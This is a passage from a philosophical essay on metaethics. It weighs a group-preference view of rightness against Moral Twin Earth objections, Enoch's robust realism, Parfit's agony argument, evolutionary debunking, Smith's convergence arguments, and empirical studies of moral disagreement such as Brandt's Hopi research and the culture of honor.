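5. But they seem to disagree, in a way that the people with the different kinds of water do not.
6. So Boyd's theory gives the wrong account of what "right" refers to.

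This is Moore's argument with planets in place of people. Horgan and Timmons think it works against nearly every form of naturalism. Naturalists must say what fixes the reference of moral words, as *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, and a critic can then imagine a planet where that thing is different. Against Jackson, for example, the critic imagines a planet with a different mature folk morality. Copp tried to answer the argument, but Horgan and Timmons replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that his attempt only made the difficulties more obvious. Freiman argues in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that the argument also threatens dispositional theories of value. Lewis's theory is one of these, and the group-preference view is closely related to it.

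Railton is in a slightly better position than Boyd. He counts the interests of everyone affected, on whichever planet they live, so the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth would not have a different standard just because they wanted different things. A critic would have to imagine that they tie "right" to something other than impartial approval. Railton would then have to say that they are not talking about rightness, and he would face much the same problem as Boyd.

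### Do the planets refer to different things?

Väyrynen thinks Boyd's theory escapes the argument if we take all its conditions seriously. If the moral views on the two planets would come together as their inhabitants reasoned further, the inhabitants were probably referring to one property all along and had different theories of it. If the views would not come together, even without bias or bad luck, then the inhabitants of at least one planet are getting steadily further from the truth about moral goodness. They must have started with worse beliefs, used worse methods or given the word a different role. The argument works only if it is clear that the inhabitants of both planets mean the same thing, and Väyrynen says this is no longer clear in any of these cases.

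The first half of this reply is convincing. The second is less so, because people often think that their opponents have bad starting points and bad methods but are still addressing the same question and getting it wrong. Väyrynen also assumes that there is a truth about moral goodness from which one of the planets is departing, but a visitor from Moral Twin Earth could say the same about us, using her own word.

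In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2002) suggests that the two planets appear to disagree because most of us are drawn both to maximising happiness and to rules that forbid using people, so each planet's morality seems to capture part of what we mean by "right". But in the thought experiment, Earthlings who had reasoned as well as possible would have considered the other planet's theory and rejected it. Merli thinks that these Earthlings would deny that the other planet's people mean "right" by their word, and that we should trust them over our intuitions. It is not clear why they would deny this, since after rejecting the theory they could just as well say that the other planet's people are mistaken about what is right.

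Other realists replace Boyd's theory of reference. On one alternative, conceptual role semantics, a moral word's role in thinking about what to do determines what it refers to. Since "right" has the same role on both planets, it refers to the same thing on both, and the disagreement is real. Defenders must then explain how that role selects one property when people on the two planets use the word to settle what to do and settle it differently.

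The other alternative, reference magnetism, comes from David Lewis. Some properties mark deeper divisions in the world than others, and words tend to refer to these properties even when people's usage fits them imperfectly. If one such property roughly fits usage on both planets, both words can refer to it. This would solve the problem, but nothing in physics or biology suggests that either producing the most happiness or following universal rules marks a deeper division than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that, for both alternatives, the theory of reference should also work for words like "gold", since anyone can invent a special theory for moral words that gives the answers realists want.

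### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

Some realists accept that people on the two planets are talking about different properties, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses. These realists then have to explain why people on both planets seem to be talking about the same property. They can use the relativists' explanations, such as metalinguistic negotiation or a clash of attitudes. Realists can consistently say that moral beliefs usually come with attitudes, so the visitor and the Earthling may want incompatible things while both speaking truly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that realism itself then doesn't explain the quarrel, and that an expressivist can explain it just as well.

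Merli accepts something like this division of labour. Once we know what is "right" in our sense and in the visitors' sense, we still have to decide what to do. He suggests a naturalist account of "right" and an expressivist account of the final "ought" that settles what to do. This preserves the disagreement, but it concedes to expressivists the part of it that people probably care about most.

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend theories like Jackson's without appealing to attitudes. They argue that people can disagree even when their words mean different things, because disagreement depends on what people believe. In one of their examples, Kano says that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. In Kano's language "conscious" means "able to speak", so they have misunderstood each other. They still disagree, because some beings who can speak are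 also conscious, and Sonya thinks that nobody should torture those.

Suppose Sonya says giving to charity is "obligatory", Kano says it isn't, and each is right in his or her own sense of the word. Sonya probably also believes that people usually have weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest. Kano probably denies this, so they contradict each other about reasons. A critic will say that they might mean different things by "reason" too. Elliott and Isserow reply that two moralities with such similar roles but different verdicts would probably still involve conflicting claims about nonmoral facts, such as how people behave. This seems optimistic, because each morality's claims about behavior could be true of its own followers, and Sonya and Kano could agree about every such fact and still quarrel about charity.

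Their reply works better against another objection by Horgan and Timmons, that Jackson's theory builds human opinions into moral concepts and leaves other beings unable to understand us. Sonya understands her own morality by knowing how its ideas relate to each other and to the rest of the world. She can understand Kano's by imagining those relations arranged differently. She could understand the Space Cannibals in the same way, but understanding what they mean by a word is not enough to disagree with them.

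None of these replies makes it certain that the two planets disagree about a moral fact. But the argument has less bearing on Bob and Sally than it first appears to. Merli observes that Horgan and Timmons grant, for the sake of argument, that a single family of properties regulates the moral judgements of all human beings, however much they differ. If so, Boyd's theory gives Bob and Sally a common subject, and Moore's original complaint fails. The complaint applies to naturalism only when different properties regulate the speakers' moral words, and the group-preference view has trouble with the Cannibals in the same situation. Naturalists like Railton and Boyd still have the advantage that, on their views, informed humanity as a whole could be wrong. But Horgan and Timmons's concession is generous. If different properties regulate moral words in different human communities, the Moral Twin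 Earth problem may arise between Bob and people in another country, or even his neighbours.

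## Realism about moral facts that no one's wants create

Horgan and Timmons argue that whatever natural property a realist equates with rightness, people on another planet could use the word for a different one. Non-naturalist realists avoid this problem by denying that rightness is a natural property. David Enoch, who calls his version robust realism, thinks that some acts are wrong, that their wrongness is a further fact beyond anything a scientist could discover about them, and that nobody's thoughts or wants make them wrong. Faraci (2012), in the review *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, describes such facts as existing "in Plato's Heaven". If they exist, informed humanity's wants are at best a good guide to them.

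### Moore's open question

Moore (1903) took the motto of *Principia Ethica* from Joseph Butler: "Everything is what it is, and not another thing." Moore thought earlier philosophers had confused goodness with other properties that good things may share, such as being pleasant.

Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "pleasant", because people wonder whether pleasant things are good, but nobody who understands the words can wonder whether pleasant things are pleasant. If the two words meant the same thing, these would be the same question. His test also applies to the group-preference view, since Sally can accept that informed humanity would want people not to have abortions and still ask whether abortion is wrong.

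The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* distinguishes this from an older argument that goes back to the seventeenth century. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then telling people that pleasant things are good would only tell them that pleasant things are pleasant, which would give them no incentive to pursue pleasure. Likewise, someone who holds that "right" is just another name for informed humanity's wants can't hope to persuade Bob to follow those wants by calling them right.

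Yudkowsky replies to Moore that two things can be identical without being obviously so. A person can understand both "41 × 271" and "11,111" without knowing that they are the same number. Yudkowsky identifies rightness with the output of a function that nobody can write down, so he would expect the question of whether that output is right to feel open. This is a good reply for anyone who offers a theory of what "right" refers to rather than a synonym for it.

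A question about the product of two numbers is settled once somebody does the multiplication, and a chemist who knows what water is can't wonder whether a glass of H₂O contains any. Chappell thinks the moral question would stay open. Even if he agreed that his extrapolated volition favoured an action, he could coherently ask whether the action was good. The defender can answer that nobody has been in that position. A person who had followed every argument that would persuade informed people would probably be persuaded too, and might have nothing left to ask. That is plausible, but he would then think the action right because of the arguments, and it is not clear that he would also think humanity's wants had made it right.

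### An error that everyone shares

Chappell worries that people's fundamental values might be wrong even if they know every fact and have worked out everything that follows from those values. On Yudkowsky's theory, such people could no longer make a moral mistake.

Andy Egan raised the same difficulty for quasi-realists, expressivists who try to make sense of the things realists say, including "I might be mistaken". As Ridge explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, the quasi-realist Simon Blackburn takes a person who says this to be worried that some improvement, such as learning more, would change his mind. Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* finds that this accounts for much of our concern about moral error, but not for concern about fundamental error, which would survive every improvement. I can think that your most stable convictions are wrong, since I may reject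 them, but I can't think this of my own, because on Blackburn's account I would have to expect them to change. So I can't be fundamentally wrong, although other people can. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats this as a charge of smugness, and proposes to weaken it by examining what is bad about being smug.

On the group-preference view, humanity as a whole cannot be wrong about morality once it is informed. Suppose human sympathy depends on faces, so informed people would feel nothing for a suffering octopus, however much they learned about it. A realist can say that these people are missing a moral fact, but someone who holds the group-preference view cannot.

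A defender may reply that the realist's doubt has no content. A realist who objects that sympathy shouldn't depend on faces is appealing to a standard of fairness. Informed people who shared that standard would already have used it to correct themselves. If nobody would accept the standard even after hearing every argument, the defender sees no sense in which they are mistaken.

This disposes of doubts that come with a reason people could recognise. It is less convincing against someone who has no particular mistake in mind but knows that human minds are only one kind among many. People have similar doubts about physics. It makes sense to think that the truth about the universe may be beyond human understanding, even though nobody can say what that truth would be. A defender has to hold that morality differs from physics in this respect, which is the point in dispute.

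### Enoch's three tests

In his introductory essay *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch argues that most people already treat morality as objective. He borrows a joke from Christine Korsgaard about a child who is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke depends on spinach being bad for him only because he dislikes it. Enoch bases a test on this joke and adds two more tests.

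| Test | A matter of taste or custom | A matter of fact | A moral matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it silly to be glad that you don't think otherwise? | It is silly to be glad that you hate spinach because it's yucky. | It is sensible to be glad that you didn't grow up in the Middle Ages, believing that the sun goes round the earth. | It is sensible to be glad that you didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, accepting slavery. |
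| What does disagreement feel like? | People who argue about milk and bitter chocolate feel that they are stating preferences. | People who argue about the causes of global warming feel that one side is right. | People who argue about abortion feel that one side is right. |
| Would it still be true if everyone thought otherwise? | Top hats would not be out of fashion if everyone wore them. | Smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. | Discrimination against women would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. |

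Enoch points out that a devout Catholic's beliefs might pass all three tests, which would show that Catholics think of their doctrines as objective truths, not that the doctrines are true. An error theorist could therefore agree with everything in the table.

Defenders of the group-preference view also have answers to the tests. They can say that people who accepted slavery were mistaken, that Bob and Sally are looking for an answer neither of them can create, and that discrimination would be wrong even if everyone approved, since informed people might not. The last test is harder if we suppose that *informed* humanity had wanted discrimination. Yudkowsky can still call it wrong, because on his rigid reading "wrong" keeps the reference that our actual minds give it. So the tests count against defining morality by present opinion, but a realist needs a different argument against Yudkowsky.

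### Standing firm

Enoch's impartiality argument, in *How Objectivity Matters* and his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), starts from a moral claim about how people should settle conflicts. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to play tennis and the other to see a film, they should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either simply to insist. But if they have to defuse a bomb, and one of them knows that the other is about to cut the wrong wire, she shouldn't toss a coin.

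Enoch thinks that serious moral conflicts are like the bomb. If two researchers must choose between a cheap experiment that hurts dogs badly and a dearer one that doesn't, the one who objects to hurting the dogs may stand firm. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch’s “Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought” Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets the argument out in steps much like these:

1. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, like a preference for tennis.
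2. Then moral conflicts are only conflicts of preference.
3. In conflicts of preference, people should find an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand firm.
4. So it is wrong to stand firm in moral conflicts.
5. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible to stand firm.
6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

Step 5 covers only cases where disagreement by itself doesn't undermine a person's reasons for her view, and where standing firm would not have terrible results.

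Enoch calls the view in step 1 a caricature, and *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, points out that the argument matters only if it also applies to views that people actually hold. It doesn't apply to the group-preference view when the disagreement is between members of the group. If "wrong" refers to what informed humanity would oppose, then the researchers disagree about a fact, as the people with the bomb do, and the one who is right may stand firm for the same reason.

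The argument has more force where informed wants differ. Suppose humans and Space Cannibals share a ship, and the Cannibals want to kill ten of the passengers while the humans want to kill none. A compromise would mean killing five. The humans should refuse, but if there is no moral standard independent of what the two groups want, Enoch can ask why the humans may insist on their own wants here when they may not do so in a disagreement over whether to play tennis. Saying that moral wants are special would only restate what needs explaining.

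Enoch's critics offer several explanations that don't require objective moral facts. The simplest is that the passengers' interests count too. Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, observes that when people disagree over whether to torture a stray dog, the dog has a far stronger interest in the outcome than anyone else, so the impartial solution is to protect it. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, suggest that anyone who judges an act right already thinks it takes proper account of everybody's interests, so when she insists on it, she isn't treating her own preference as more important just because it is hers.

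Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, question step 3. If you own two watches and I would like both, you don't owe me one. They think that whether to compromise depends on how important it is for someone to get her way, whether or not the conflict is moral. Two friends who differ slightly about which of two charities they should help for an afternoon should compromise, although their difference is moral. If one friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog for fun, the other should refuse, even if they agree that it is wrong and so have no moral disagreement. Manne and Sobel add that the pressure to compromise seems weaker when one person's preference is much better informed than the other's, which especially helps anyone who bases morality on informed preferences.

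People are sometimes entitled to stand firm in a dispute even when neither side is right. *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair 2014) gives the example of two nations that claim the same small river island, which is central to both their national stories. Even if no fact makes one claim better, it seems permissible for each to refuse a coin toss. Sinclair thinks moral concerns are often like this, since people hold them deeply, endorse them on reflection and want others to share them. This explains why the humans are entitled to refuse to bargain with the Cannibals, but it may equally explain why the Cannibals are entitled to refuse too. A realist will say that only the humans are entitled to refuse. A defender of the group-preference view can agree that this is true by the human standard, but the two still disagree about whether there is any other standard.

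### Not caring about agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against subjectivism about reasons, the theory that people have reasons to do only what would serve their wants. Most versions of the theory first idealise those wants in some way. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, takes the agony argument to be Parfit's favourite because it is the only one Parfit calls "decisive". Its premises are that we have reasons now to avoid future agony and that subjectivists cannot account for this.

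One argument for realism starts from the case of a man who will be in agony next week unless he sees a dentist today. He knows this, reasons well and can picture the pain, but he doesn't care about the pain, and seeing the dentist would serve nothing else he wants. A subjectivist seems to have to say that he has no reason to go, though nearly everyone thinks he has a very good one. If agony can give him a reason that doesn't depend on his wants, some facts about what people should do are independent of wants, and moral facts may be too.

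A subjectivist might doubt that a fully informed man could be indifferent to his own future agony, because anyone who fully imagined it would want to avoid it. This is probably true of human beings, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "informed". If the subjectivist makes caring about agony part of that meaning, he has put one of the right wants into the definition. Sobel accepts that we have a reason to avoid future agony, but argues that subjectivists can explain it. One explanation is that people in agony want it to end. Next week the man will badly want to have seen the dentist, and a subjectivist can say that this future want gives him a reason today. But if wants are the only source of reasons, it is odd that a want he doesn't yet have and doesn't care about should give him one.

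The group-preference view faces a similar case. Suppose that informed humanity would not care about agony more than a century away, and could save money by burying a poison that will leak in 150 years. If the unborn belong to the group, their wants count against burying it, but otherwise the view implies that burying it is not wrong. Yudkowsky can reply that our actual informed wants surely extend that far, so burying the poison is wrong as we use the word. That gives the right verdict, but the people who buried the poison, like his paperclip machine, would be making no mistake by their own standards. Parfit would say that they were failing to respond to a reason they had.

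This is probably the realists' best argument, because so few people are willing to deny the first premise. It will not persuade those who think the indifferent man is strange but not mistaken.

### Whether we need these facts

Even someone who wants such facts to exist may wonder why anyone should believe in them. Harman challenges realists by pointing out that we seem able to explain everything we observe, including people's moral beliefs, without moral facts. This challenge strengthens Mackie's argument from queerness.

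Enoch replies that deciding what to do, like explaining the world, is a project we can't reasonably give up. A woman deciding whether to have an abortion is looking for an answer, not just picking as she might between two identical tins on a shelf. Enoch thinks that in looking for an answer, she commits herself to there being facts about what she has reason to do. If we may believe in electrons because explanation requires them, we may also believe in these facts because deliberation requires them.

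The comparison is weak in one respect, because science has a long record of successful predictions and deliberation has nothing like it. Sepielli also doubts that the feeling of looking for an answer commits anyone to much. A stick in water looks bent, but that appearance no longer commits you to anything once you believe it is an illusion. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think that a person doesn't have to assume facts of Enoch's kind to look for an answer she can't simply invent. She might be trying to work out which choice would produce the most happiness, and that doesn't depend on her attitudes even if her caring about it does. On the group-preference view, the woman also has an answer to find, namely what informed people would want. Björnsson and Francén Olinder report Enoch's response that deliberation loses much of its appeal if the answer depends on our attitudes. Some people feel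 that way, but not everyone does.

### How we could know them

If moral facts have no effects, as Enoch believes, nobody can see or measure them. In *Is Morality Given?*, Yudkowsky's character Subhan asks how a universe in which murder is wrong differs from one in which it is right, and how anyone could detect the difference. Obert, who thinks morality is more than preference, answers that murder seems wrong in the way that the sky seems blue, and asks Subhan not to press him on what the sky is or how he sees it.

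The trouble with this answer is that scientists can now explain how Obert sees the sky, and their explanation involves blue light reaching his eyes. Enoch prefers to compare morality with mathematics. Few people doubt that there is mathematical knowledge, even though numbers don't reach anyone's eyes either. He suggests that whatever turns out to explain mathematical knowledge may explain moral knowledge as well. He also points out that people have ways of working on moral questions.

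Mathematicians, however, agree about nearly everything they have proved and mostly agree about where to start, while moral thinkers agree about neither. Enoch attributes some of this disagreement to self-interest, which may be why the rich tend to believe in property rights and the poor in the welfare state. He adds that philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about whether disagreement counts against objectivity, so anyone who argues from moral disagreement has to explain why the argument doesn't undermine itself. This is a fair warning, but it shows only that the argument needs care, and realists still have to explain how we know moral facts.

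### Natural selection

Subhan has a better argument. If morality is independent of human nature, he says, it is a remarkable coincidence that the things we evolved to value, such as love, are also objectively valuable. Natural selection made people love their mates and children because this helped them leave descendants. He thinks the ancient Greeks could have worked out that human beings evolved from romance and parental love alone, if only they had thought of natural selection. Obert suggests that we may have evolved in harmony with morality by luck. Subhan dismisses this, and Obert concedes that it was not very plausible.

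Sharon Street published a well-known evolutionary debunking argument against moral realism in 2006. She argued that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. A realist must then either accept that our moral beliefs are true only by chance, if they are true at all, or find some connection between selection and the moral facts.

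Enoch claims to have found one that does not require the facts to cause anything. It has three steps:

1. Survival is, in general, good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures who believed that what helped them survive was good.
3. So their beliefs about what was good tended to be true.

In Faraci's terms, a third factor, survival, produces a "pre-established harmony" between the beliefs and the facts. Enoch has thus replaced Obert's luck with an explanation. Sepielli asks what entitles Enoch to begin with the claim that survival is good, since this is one of the beliefs under suspicion. A Cannibal philosopher could begin with the claim that killing is good, add that selection favoured Cannibals who believed it, and conclude that his species has a reliable moral sense. Enoch will say that his starting point is true and the Cannibal's is false, and he may be right, but the Cannibal would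 say the same in defence of his own.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder find the explanation too easy for another reason. They argue that we would find our moral beliefs just as plausible if they were false, so their plausibility can't indicate that they are true. Enoch answers critics of this kind by saying that we should give up any theory of knowledge that implies nobody knows racist discrimination is unjust. That is sensible, but it does not favour his realism over the group-preference view, because we could also keep the knowledge by giving up the claim that moral facts are independent of us.

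A realist can instead say that evolution made people intelligent, and that they used their intelligence to discover moral truths, much as they discovered that there are infinitely many primes. This account fits some moral beliefs quite well, such as the belief that a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour, which probably never helped anyone survive. But moral reasoning needs starting points, and these, such as the belief that suffering is bad, look very much like products of natural selection.

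If "right" refers to what we would want when informed, the process that shaped our wants also explains why we have the moral standard we do. The group-preference view therefore has no coincidence to explain, which is perhaps its greatest advantage over robust realism.

### Why anyone should obey

Subhan also asks why anyone should care about a morality that is independent of human wants. He adapts an old argument about religion. If God commands something because it is right, then rightness comes from somewhere else, and if it is right only because God commands it, we can ask why we should obey. Subhan replaces "God" with "morality" and asks why we should obey his stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder". He thinks only a pitiful mind would abandon love and happiness just to have an authority to follow.

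Obert would not obey the tablet, and presumably neither would Enoch. Realists can say that a bare command is not a moral fact, since acts are wrong *because* of other things about them, such as the pain they cause. But then the link between pain and wrongness needs explaining. Enoch accepts that the most basic links between ordinary facts and moral ones have no further explanation, and Faraci reports that Enoch dismisses the principle they violate as a "piece of metaphysical dogma". If nothing explains why pain is bad, the fact that it is bad resembles the writing on the tablet, except that we find it obvious. This makes it hard to answer Mackie's complaint that objective values would be queer.

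"Why should I obey?" can be a request for a reason or for a motive. Someone who asks for a reason to do what he has most reason to do has already been given one, and realists can fairly decline to give another. As for motives, Enoch denies that moral judgements must move everyone who makes them. A cruel man may know that torturing dogs is wrong and enjoy it more for that reason. So objective moral facts will move only people who care about doing right, just as informed humanity's wants will move only people who care about those wants. But a realist can say that the cruel man has a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants. An error theorist can reply that nobody has made sense of that kind of reason.

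### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have tried to make non-naturalism easier to accept. In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), they argue that some moral claims, which they call moral fixed points, are conceptual truths like "Bachelors are unmarried." One of their examples is that, for beings like us, there is always something wrong with killing a fellow person for fun. If a community rejected all such claims, whatever code it followed would not be a moral code, even a mistaken one.

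If some moral truths, such as the wrongness of murder, are true because of the concepts involved, then "Thou Shalt Murder" could never turn out to be the true morality, just as no one could discover a married bachelor. Moral knowledge would also be less mysterious, since people could learn these truths by understanding the concepts. And it would be no coincidence that evolved creatures got them right, provided that they had moral concepts.

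It may be a conceptual truth that all witches have magic powers, but this doesn't show that there are any witches. An error theorist can likewise say that killing for fun would be wrong if anything were, but that nothing is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can reply that they claim unconditionally that certain acts are wrong, and that such acts do take place. But then it is less clear that their claims are true by virtue of concepts alone, since an error theorist who denies them seems to understand the word "wrong" perfectly well.

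Fixed points wouldn't settle much with the Cannibals either. The Cannibals could agree that killing for fun is "wrong" in the human sense, observe that their own code uses a different concept, and ask why they should live by ours. Yudkowsky would describe them in almost the same way. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau still want to say that the human concept picks out something that really matters, and the conceptual truth alone can't show that.

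## Whether informed people would come to want the same things

Defenders of the group-preference view need a good deal of agreement among human beings, but they don't need it from the Cannibals, whom nobody expects to adopt our view of murder. If informed people would agree about abortion, the question Bob and Sally are arguing about has an answer. If they would split into large camps, as people do now, "wrong" may refer to nothing when Bob applies it to abortion or, on Yudkowsky's strict theory, to a different standard from Sally's.

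Complete agreement is too much to hope for. Even if everyone were informed and only one person in a million dissented, there would be about 8,000 dissenters. A rule for combining wants could cope with that many. Agreement could also be partial. Informed people might be nearly unanimous about slavery but split over abortion, and then the definition would settle whether slavery is wrong but not whether abortion is.

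The other theories depend less on whether informed people would agree. Relativists expect lasting disagreement, but they could accept that human standards happen to coincide. Error theorists think that even a want shared by everybody would lack the authority people claim for morality. Realism is compatible with either outcome, since people may all find the moral truth or may never find it. Astronomers agree that Mars has two moons, but the moons don't exist because astronomers agree. So agreement among informed people would remove a threat to the group-preference view without showing that the view is true.

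### Every possible reasoner

Michael Smith made the boldest claim about agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to reconcile three ideas that seem to conflict: that moral questions have objective answers, that people who judge an act right are normally moved to do it, and that beliefs don't move anyone without desires. He proposed that moral facts are facts about what we would desire if our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he gave up an important part of this argument.

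In the original theory, a person's desires are open to criticism if he lacks relevant facts, or if vividly imagining getting what he wants would make him lose or gain a desire. His desires should also be fairly general and form a unified whole. Smith saw that two people could meet all these conditions and still want very different things. He therefore added that something is desirable only if *everyone* whose desires were immune to criticism would desire it. If these people's desires would not converge, nothing is desirable and there are no moral facts.

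"Everyone" here includes every possible being. Smith asks us to suppose that all actual people wanted only to maximize pleasure in the world. Their agreement would be accidental, and in a world where everybody wanted something else, the moral facts would be different. Requiring every possible being to agree is much stronger than Lewis's requirement, which concerned only what "we" would value.

We can also easily imagine beings that don't seem to meet this requirement. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine knows all the facts and makes no mistakes about how to get what it wants. Its one desire is about as general and unified as a desire can be. Smith has to say either that such a machine is impossible or that it violates some further standard of reason. Yudkowsky can accept that the machine is possible and violates no standard of reason, because he ties "right" to human minds.

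Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony tomorrow over a mild headache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he suffers and wishes he had chosen otherwise. Parfit thought this man plainly irrational. Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism appeared in 2006, defends such characters, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values, so if this man's values are consistent, he is making no mistake. She thinks he seems irrational partly because philosophers describe him in only a line or two, and that if we imagined him in full, we would find him alien rather than irrational.

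Both examples are imaginary, but Smith's claim covers all possible reasoners, not just human beings, so a single possible exception is enough to refute it. The paperclip machine is harder to dismiss than the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays because, unlike him, it never regrets anything.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith argued that ideal reasoners would converge. He thought that when coherent people change their minds about what is desirable, their desires change to match. He expected arguments about what is desirable to improve as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. People would then drop convictions that the arguments did not support. At the limit, they would all have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so the same desires.

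Smith now thinks this argument fails, and he explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at their work, and each has studied the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that right conduct follows principles people could justify to each other. Smith cannot say that the ideal reasoner is whoever started from true premises, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there are any moral truths. In 1994 he had suggested that less-than-ideal reasoners are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he could not say what these are without assuming which conclusions are correct.

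Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a standard for what makes a good one. A good parasite, for instance, is good at feeding off its host. Agents have desires and act on their beliefs about how to satisfy them, and being sensitive to reasons makes them better agents. An ideal agent would do what he had most reason to do in any circumstances, and not by luck. His own earlier desires could get in the way, if satisfying them ruins what he will want later, and other people could interfere with him at any time.

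Smith therefore thinks an ideal agent must have two desires. One is that all agents have the abilities they need to learn about the world and get what they want. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, unless that person's aims require interfering with others. Ideal agents all share these desires because anyone who lacked them would not be ideal. They can differ in everything else they want, such as whether to spend their lives gardening or composing operas. Smith now thinks he was wrong in 1994 to require agreement about these other desires.

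He can apply this to both characters. The man who ignores future Tuesdays interferes with himself, because on Monday he chooses what he will desperately want to escape on Tuesday. The paperclip machine would interfere with nearly everyone.

The weak point is the step from one agent's success to his concern for others. An agent can carry out his plans more reliably if other people don't interfere with him, but it is much less clear why not interfering with them would help him do so. A tyrant whom nobody can resist is very good at getting what he wants. Smith answers that this success is fragile, because the tyrant would fail if he lost his power, whereas ideal agents who live among other ideal agents don't depend on being stronger than their neighbours. This is true, but a tyrant who expects to stay in power has little reason to care that he would do badly without it. Smith could say that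 the tyrant is still a defective agent, but the tyrant could accept this without changing how he rules.

Smith also admits that his argument is very vague about how to weigh the desire to help against the desire not to interfere. In the case of abortion, for example, leaving a pregnant woman to decide for herself respects her use of her abilities, but if a foetus is among those who ought to acquire such abilities, there is also a reason to protect it. Smith suggests that people may have to settle some of these questions by agreeing on social rules. So even if the argument works, Bob and Sally could both become ideal agents and still need to negotiate.

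### Between one morality and none

Smith in 1994 and Street hold nearly opposite views on whether informed people would come to want the same things. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy on LessWrong, describes the positions between them in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. He does not claim to know which of the six is true.

| What might be the case | What it would mean for Bob and Sally |
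|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should want, and most advanced minds discover them and come to share similar wants. | There is one answer, which they and most other intelligent beings could find. |
| There are facts about what everyone should value, but they move only a part of each mind. | There is one answer, but even when informed they might want other things as well. |
| There are no such facts, but there are correct ways of turning a person's jumble of emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences. | Each has a correct answer, and the two may differ. |
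| There is no correct method, but each person's reflection would settle on one set of preferences. | Each has an answer that depends on his or her own psychology. |
| A person's reflection could end in very different places, depending on small accidents. | There may be no fact about what even Bob alone would want. |
| There are no facts about what is rational either. | Neither could say that the other was reasoning badly. |

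In the first row, Dai supposes that minds like the paperclip machine would arise occasionally but would either remain a minor presence or be taken over by more sophisticated minds. He thinks Yudkowsky's position is closest to the third row or perhaps the fourth.

Dai's list is about intelligent beings in general. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that most humans might share similar preferences once they became consistent, even if minds in general had nothing in common. Dai regarded this as a subdivision of positions he had already listed, but it matters most here because a group-preference view for humanity needs this combination. Another participant pointed out that intelligent species might share preferences for evolutionary reasons, even if there were no facts about what to prefer. For example, a species that could not cooperate would be unlikely to build cities.

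The fifth row is the worst for the group-preference view. Dai imagines that the result of reflection might depend on whether you drank coffee beforehand, or on the order in which you came across the arguments. If so, the difficulty begins with Bob alone, because he has no informed wants to combine with Sally's.

### The Hopi and the culture of honour

Whether informed people would come to want the same things is largely an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope to achieve. Many disagreements are not radical. People who argue about the death penalty, for example, often disagree about its effects, and evidence could in principle settle that. Some disagreements are only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, each may be judging only what suits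 its own circumstances.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differing beliefs about the facts could not explain. In a study published in 1954, he compared the moral attitudes of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, with those of white Americans. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and the adults did not object. Brandt checked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or held some other belief that would make the game seem harmless. He found none, and concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitudes.

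That is suggestive, but it is hard to rule out every difference in belief. The Hopi might have agreed that birds feel pain without ever picturing it in detail, and idealisation is supposed to correct this kind of failure. White Americans of the 1950s were hardly in a good position either, since many of them ate chicken without thinking about how the chickens had lived.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have used research by the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett to argue that radical disagreement exists. Certain kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North, which Cohen and Nisbett explained by a "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland. Thieves can take everything a herdsman owns in a night, and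 they are more likely to leave him alone if he has a reputation for violent revenge.

Cohen and Nisbett also ran an experiment in which a stranger secretly working for them bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Students from the South were more upset than students from the North, and their levels of stress hormone and testosterone rose more. This shows a difference in temper more clearly than a difference in moral belief, since a man can be furious about an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. In another experiment, which bears more directly on morality, the researchers wrote to employers posing as a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North.

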